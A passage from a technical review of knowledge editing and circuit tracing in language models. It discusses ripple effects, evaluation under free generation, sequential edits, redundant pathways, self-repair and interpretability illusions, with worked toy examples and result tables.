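Zhao and colleagues also looked for the two steps inside the network by restoring one head at a time. Of 720 heads, 54 had a noticeable effect. Fourteen mainly helped with the intermediate answer, such as Portugal, nine with the final answer, and 31 with both. The heads for the intermediate answer had a median layer of 23, and those for the final answer had a median layer of 31, which fits a two-stage computation. However, they measured the effect on the intermediate answer by asking for it directly, so a head that helps the model output "Portugal" might have no effect when Portugal is only a step towards naming its president.

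A single MCircKE edit changed scores on two general benchmarks by no more than a quarter of a point, but those benchmarks don't test whether the edit left similar facts unchanged. Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits. The circuits for different facts overlapped far more than random circuits would, so many successive edits might interfere with each other in the shared heads.

### Predicting which other facts will change

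Baser and colleagues use "ripple effects" more narrowly, to mean unwanted changes. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) had argued that such changes come mainly from correlations between facts in the model's internal representations. Baser and colleagues' method, CLaRE, uses this idea to predict these changes before an edit. It scores two facts by the cosine similarity of their residual streams at the last subject token, the measure that correlated closely with the effects of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL.

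The residual stream comes from the last layer in the range that causal tracing identified, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3. If nobody has traced a model, a layer about a third of the way up works almost as well.

Across five editing methods and these three models, CLaRE's score had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 with how much the logits moved. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method, GradSim, which compares the gradients of the two facts and reached only 0.39 to 0.69. GradSim also needs far more storage, since a gradient for one fact in GPT-2 XL takes 6.2 gigabytes, compared with 6,400 bytes for CLaRE's vector. CLaRE's advantage seems real, but its exact accuracy is uncertain because the CLaRE paper gives a correlation of 0.88 in one table and 0.65 in another for one editing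 method on Llama 3, apparently for the same pairs and layer.

Because the vectors are so small, Baser and colleagues could compare 11,427 facts with each other. Pairs that scored below about 0.7 hardly affected each other, but above that score the effects rose sharply. In GPT-J, the actress Kate Winslet's British citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. Editing that fact would be a demanding test of any editing method, and the list of those 1,257 facts shows which ones to check afterwards.

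A high score means that an edit may affect a related fact, not that it will. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a score of 0.88, but changing Denmark's capital to London changed the probability of "Stockholm" by only about 7 percent. However, Baser and colleagues define small effects loosely. They also count a shift of 2.12 in log-probability as minimal, which is a factor of about eight if they used natural logarithms.

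CLaRE also cannot distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. A model that reads from left to right has the same residual stream at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". These two facts therefore score exactly 1, although an edit to the city should leave the designer unchanged. A prompt about the tower's country that also began with "The Eiffel Tower" would score 1 too, and the country should change with the city. Baser and colleagues suggest using CLaRE to choose which facts an editing method should protect, but they haven't yet built such a method. Someone would still have to decide which related facts should stay the same.

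### When the model has to write the answer itself

Even the success rates for single edits depend on how researchers test the model. In the usual test, the model sees the earlier tokens of the correct answer while it predicts each later one. If the new answer is "University of Glasgow", researchers give the model "University of" before it predicts "Glasgow", which a user would not do. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) compared this test with one where the model generates its whole answer freely.

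The table gives the percentage of successful edits on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, first in the usual test and then with free generation. QAEdit is a dataset of ordinary questions. Every edit started from the original model.

| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 86.7 | 100.0 → 61.1 |
| MEND | 96.7 → 28.8 | 99.7 → 47.8 | 94.2 → 33.3 |
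| ROME | 96.4 → 74.1 | 99.6 → 83.6 | 95.5 → 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 → 68.5 | 99.7 → 79.7 | 92.9 → 55.2 |

The drop was smallest on CounterFact for every method, probably because most of its objects are single tokens, so the usual test has no earlier part of the answer to supply. The choice of test also affects which method looks best. On zsRE, fine-tuning beat ROME in the usual test but did much worse when the model had to write the answer itself. On reworded questions from QAEdit, ROME's success rate fell from 74.4 to 41.1 percent.

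### Many edits in succession

Small losses on single facts compound when a question depends on several of them. If each fact in a three-step question has a 90 percent chance of surviving a series of edits, and the chances are independent, all three survive 73 percent of the time. At 60 percent per fact, this falls to 22 percent. Zhong and colleagues applied up to 3,000 edits at once and found that accuracy on multi-step questions kept falling as the number of edits grew, for every method they tried.

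Successive rounds of editing can do even more damage. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, made 1,000 edits to each of three models, in rounds of 100 for methods that edit in batches. Their own method, also called SCAN, uses transcoder features and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Build an attribution graph for the old answer.
2. Add up each feature's direct and indirect influence. If a feature contributes 0.1 directly, and also contributes 0.5 to a second feature that passes on 0.4 of its input, its total influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. With all direct influences in a matrix A, the totals are A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
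3. Keep the most influential features that are active at the subject's last token.
4. Use gradient descent to change these features' write vectors until the model gives the new answer, and save the result.
5. For each later prompt, compare its important features with every saved set. If the shared features make up more than a quarter of the combined set, add the saved change to the residual stream.

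Step 3 removes features that are too general. For example, prompts about the native languages of two different people activated the same language features, so changing those features would have affected the model's answers about both people. In Qwen3-8B, the comparison in step 5 matched only 42 percent of rewordings of an edited fact when it used features from all positions, but 99 percent when it used features from the subject's last token. With the last-token features, it also correctly excluded 93 percent of prompts about other subjects.

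The table gives efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity on CounterFact after all 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit is designed to change the weights only in directions that leave other facts unchanged. GRACE stores corrections outside the weights, as SCAN does.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 5.0 / 2.8 / 4.4 | 9.3 / 5.4 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 55.4 / 18.4 / 32.6 | 91.9 / 25.9 / 74.5 | 97.7 / 39.6 / 45.9 |
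| GRACE | 100 / 0.4 / 99.8 | 100 / 0.7 / 100 | 100 / 1.0 / 99.8 |
| SCAN | 100 / 89.3 / 92.0 | 100 / 98.3 / 93.0 | 100 / 86.7 / 95.1 |

MEMIT had successfully inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J when it calculated them all together, so the number of facts alone doesn't explain its collapse. Each new round of edits starts from a model that earlier rounds have already altered. The settings Liu and colleagues chose for MEMIT may also have contributed. On six general benchmarks, the accuracy of models edited with MEMIT fell towards zero after 2,000 edits, while models edited with SCAN kept their original ability after 3,000.

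SCAN is stable because it keeps the original model and applies a saved change only when a prompt triggers it. However, every new prompt needs its own attribution graph, which takes much more computation than answering the prompt. The method also depends on how reliably the transcoder's features indicate the subject.

Liu and colleagues did not test multi-step questions or other ripple effects. A question about the Eiffel Tower's height may well activate enough of the same features to trigger the change towards "Rome", and CounterFact's specificity score would miss this because it uses questions about other subjects. The same change could make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Italy" when asked which country the tower is in, just as the model edited by Yao and colleagues gave "China" as a currency.

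## Whether a traced pathway is the only one and the real one

Methods such as MCircKE and SCAN use tracing to decide which parts of a model to change. They work best if no other parts can produce the same fact and if the model uses the traced parts in normal operation. But a model may have a second route to the answer that still works after an edit to the first. An intervention may also produce the right answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

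### Contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia 2.8B, the model from the athlete experiments, arrives at an answer at the last position of the prompt. For each attention head, they calculated how much it adds to the answer's logit, and how much of that comes from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. They found four mechanisms:

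- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They copy the subject's attributes regardless of the question, so one of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many answers that fit the relation, such as the names of countries, without favouring the right one.
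- Mixed heads copy from both.
- MLPs at the last position also promote many answers that fit the relation.

Here is how these might combine for the Space Needle, with invented numbers:

| Token | From relation heads and MLPs | From subject heads | Total logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Denver | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| tower | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The relation heads and MLPs alone would leave "Seattle" tied with "Denver", and the subject heads alone would leave it tied with "tower". Together they put "Seattle" ahead by 2.

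This matters for tracing because many researchers measure the difference between two logits. The difference between "Seattle" and "Denver" is 2 with or without the relation heads, so by this measure the heads would seem to do nothing. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of a well-known study of GPT-2 small, which used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Comparing "Mary" with "John" explained how the model chooses between the names, but not why it produces a name at all.

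The evidence is limited because the team used only a few hand-written prompts and counted a fact as recalled if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They checked other models only briefly, and early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### When removing a part changes nothing

Contributions that add up can each be necessary. In a toy example from Chughtai and colleagues, a network tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is even, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracts 1.5. A positive total means yes, and 12 gets 0.5. If either addition were removed, no number would get a positive total.

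Now suppose that two routes can each produce "Seattle" on their own. Each adds 4 to its logit, and the best rival has a logit of 3:

- With both routes, "Seattle" wins by 8 to 3.
- With either one removed, it still wins by 4 to 3.
- With both removed, it loses by 0 to 3.

If two routes each add 4 to the logit of "Seattle" and either is enough to produce that answer, a researcher who removes one route at a time and checks only the answer will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Measuring the logit would reveal the mistake, because each removal lowers it by 4. But if the second route is a backup that becomes active only when the first is missing, the logit is 4 in the intact model and stays at 4 when either route is removed, so measuring it doesn't reveal the mistake.

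Language models compensate, at least in part, when a component is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time during factual recall and found that another layer made up for the missing output. They also found that late MLPs lower the logit of the most probable token. They were surprised to see these effects in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

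Compensation is incomplete, however, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that its size varies considerably from prompt to prompt. The paper identifies two causes, neither of which requires a second copy of the fact. One is the rescaling before the output, which enlarges the remaining contributions, as it did in the pruned sparse models. The other is a small number of neurons that normally counteract what the head writes. For example, if a head adds 3 to the logit for "Seattle" and these neurons respond by subtracting 1, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2.

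Researchers can detect compensation by comparing a component's direct contribution to the logit with how much the logit drops when they remove that component. To find backups, they also have to remove components together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

### Where a newly learned fact is recalled

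Nief, Reber and colleagues tested two routes separately and together in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025). They fine-tuned four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 invented films, each starring two real actors. This gave them an old and a new version of each model, and only the new one had learned who starred with whom.

They then gave the old version a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and switched to the new weights only while the model processed certain tokens. This changes only how the model processes the incoming activations, whereas activation patching changes the activations themselves.

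Using the fine-tuned weights at only two positions, the first actor's name and the last token, gave nearly the same accuracy as the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave accuracy close to zero. This second test removes both routes at once, so neither can make up for the loss of the other.

The strength of the two routes varied between models. Using the new weights only at the last token worked much better in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, even though the old weights had processed the actor's name and so could not have added the new fact at the name. GPT-2 XL seemed to depend more on the name. It still did fairly well when only the last token kept its old weights, while the other three models scored close to zero.

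Nief and colleagues also looked for the parts responsible at the last token. They used the fact that models trained on "A starred with B" generally don't learn "B starred with A". One version of the model was trained on each pair in one order only, so it learned the form of the task but not the facts in the test. Another was trained on both orders. In Gemma and Llama, the weights specific to the facts were mostly in the late MLPs and in the matrix that writes the attention heads' output to the residual stream. The rest of attention only had to learn the form of the task.

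The late MLPs therefore helped recall these facts, whereas Geva and colleagues had found that late attention heads extract facts that earlier MLPs added at the subject. Part of the difference may come from training, because Nief and colleagues fine-tuned intensively on a few sentence patterns. Each route became weaker when they used a lower learning rate and mixed in other text. The routes were also weaker for 20 real films described in Wikipedia articles. The usual measure was lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name was among the top five tokens. Facts learned in pretraining may follow other routes.

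### A second path through other layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for second routes to facts from pretraining. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36. Their method works like this for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is":

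1. Find the earliest layer after which the name needs no further processing. To test a layer, copy the name's residual stream from there into all later layers and check whether the model still answers "German". In this example it is layer 9.
2. Run the same prompt about Bill Gates, which gives "English", and save the activations at his name.
3. Feed the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" straight into a later layer, and use the Gates activations in the layers skipped. Jumping to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 still gives "German", so layer 4 is the first step of the path.
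4. Continue from the output of layer 4, always making the largest jump that preserves the answer. The next step is layer 8.

To find an alternative path, they repeated the search without the limit from step 1, so the path could end in a later layer. The lengths in the table count the embeddings as one step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First path: average final layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
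| First path: average length | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average final layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Alternative path: average length | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The start of one path could also be joined to the end of the other for about a third of the prompts. So several combinations of layers can turn the same name into something the model can extract the answer from.

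"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the first paths skipped no layers. "Redundant" also needs care, because Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the model uses the later layers for this purpose in an ordinary run. The search is biased towards late layers because it always makes the largest possible jump. In a variant that did not feed activations from another name into the skipped layers, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, but the number of steps hardly changed. The experiment shows what later layers can do with a name that reaches them almost unprocessed, which never happens in an ordinary run. But the search finds only one path at a time, so there may be many more.

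Hochman and colleagues propose that their result explains why Hase and colleagues found that tracing doesn't predict where edits work. They suggest that an edit succeeds at any layer the model needs to recall the fact, whether or not the fact is stored there. But the model doesn't strictly need a layer if another path can bypass it.

### Patches that create a pathway

A patch can produce the wanted answer through a pathway that carries no signal in any normal run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for patches that replace an activation along only one direction. Researchers often find such directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to search for the direction whose patch best produces the wanted answer.

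A network with three hidden units can show the problem. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, which always equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

The input 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second input into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. We can also patch along the diagonal between the first two units, which keeps their difference and replaces their sum. The difference stays 1 and the sum becomes 5, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, or 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This patch gives the correct output without changing the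 third unit, which carries the signal. It does so by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

Real MLPs have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, a matrix turns an MLP's 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names occurs twice, and that later heads use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but had no significant role. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then compared several patches. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 percent means the model preferred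 the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers. Because the random weights had learned nothing, that direction's effect can't have come from anything stored in the MLP.

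They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Trained directions in MLPs could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they patched the whole MLP activation or removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also showed that a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along one such direction. If most MLPs between the subject and the answer contain such a direction, a rank-one edit can work in any of them, wherever the model stores the fact. This gives a more specific explanation for the result of Hase and colleagues.

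### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions reflect how a network really represents information, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part changes the direction to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this new direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the original direction fails the test even though it is genuine.

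This calculation depends on the length of the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line through it, which stretches it back to length 1, and the patch then gives 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that stretching would make the direction look worse, but in this example it restores the full effect. The test still doesn't work here, because the misleading diagonal also passes. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it becomes the same line once the disconnected part is removed. The toy network explains the phenomenon well but can't show whether the test is reliable in larger networks.

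Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small to count as finding any structure. The trained direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, and that three components with an effect of nearly 50 percent each would together change the answer.

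The remaining disagreement is about contributions that cancel. One can describe the MLP as containing two parts that both carry the signal but have opposite effects, with the patch changing only one of them. Wu and colleagues would find such hidden structure interesting. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain a pair that cancels almost exactly. The name for the phenomenon matters little to someone who wants to know how the model normally answers, since the MLP as a whole does not push towards the patched answer.

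### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check. If an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the answer in the opposite direction.

In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a small Qwen model completes a film review with "great" or "terrible". They patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the review. Replacing only one direction in that state, trained with DAS, moved the answer three times as far. If the whole state's effect is 1, the rest of the state must therefore have an effect of about −2. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they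 changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

Inside the network, patching directions trained with the usual objective also had larger effects than patching the whole state in most cases, even in some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Someone using these directions to map where a model processes a fact would mark some places that play no measurable part in it.

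In the results of Makelov and colleagues, the check flags the direction in the MLP, which scored 46.7 percent while the whole MLP scored −8 percent. The direction in the residual stream also scored about 17 points higher than the whole stream, so training may have inflated its effect too. The check would miss the diagonal in the toy network, because patching all three hidden units also gives 5.

### The same circuit with different scores

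A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues explain that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

In the Space Needle table, whether a circuit containing only the subject heads is faithful depends on what replaces the rest of the model. The whole model prefers "Seattle" to "tower" by 2 logits. If everything outside the circuit is set to zero, both words have a logit of 2, so the circuit reproduces none of this preference. If everything outside the circuit is instead replaced with its average over prompts about the cities of other landmarks, the relation heads still add 2 to every city. "Seattle" then leads "tower" by 4 to 2, and the same circuit is perfectly faithful.

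Neither score is wrong. With zeros, the circuit has to produce a city and choose the right one. With averages, the first part is already done, so the circuit only has to choose the right city. Measuring "Seattle" against "Denver" would give a perfect score under both ablations. Reporting several ablations and comparisons shows which part of the task the circuit explains, but it won't produce a single correct score.

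### Several explanations for one network

Even with a fixed method, the data may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports on networks trained on simple functions of true-or-false inputs and small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from possible algorithms and looked for matching activations, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

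For example, a small network with two inputs, a and b, that can each be 0 or 1 can be interpreted in two ways. It has two neurons, n₁ = max(0, a + b) and n₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and its output, n₁ − 2n₂, is positive only when exactly one input is 1.

One description is that n₁ counts the ones and n₂ cancels the count when it reaches two. Another is that n₁ detects "at least one" and n₂ detects "both", and the network outputs yes when the first is true and the second is not. Both descriptions give the right yes or no for all four inputs, and after any swap of a neuron's value between inputs.

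Researchers can tell them apart here by looking at the exact output. If n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 0, the output is 2, which makes sense for a count but not for an on-or-off detector. Researchers who score only whether the answer changed would miss this difference.

How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who edits a fact can use any explanation that correctly predicts the edit's side effects. But two explanations whose predictions match on every test so far may give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which is also why readers argued over whether transcoders that skip steps are a problem. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several criteria. This would reduce the number of candidates, though it might still leave more than one.

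### Which controls help

Each common control addresses only some of these problems. Comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size shows whether the choice of components matters, but not whether the circuit is the only one. Oskin's searches also found quite different sets that were sufficient. The comparison is also unfair if only the chosen set was trained. For trained directions, a better control repeats the search in a component with randomised weights. If the method succeeds there too, it can't show that the original component stored anything.

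Testing on new prompts exposes explanations that fit only the original examples, such as the pronoun shortcut in the pruned sparse models, but it doesn't expose dormant pathways. When Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, the misleading direction still worked.

Researchers can test a tracing method on a network whose mechanism they already know, such as one written by hand, by comparing the method's explanation with the correct one. A method that fails this test deserves little trust on other networks. Passing is weaker evidence, because a language model has many components that can compensate for others, and a hand-written network may have none.

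These controls leave two problems largely unsolved. Nobody can remove every combination of components in a language model, so a search for backups can find them but can't rule them out. It is also hard to show that a model normally uses a pathway that works under intervention. Recording activations in unaltered runs helps, because a pathway that never varies with the fact can't be carrying it. But variation doesn't show that the model uses the pathway, since the first unit in the toy network varies with every input and has no effect on the output.
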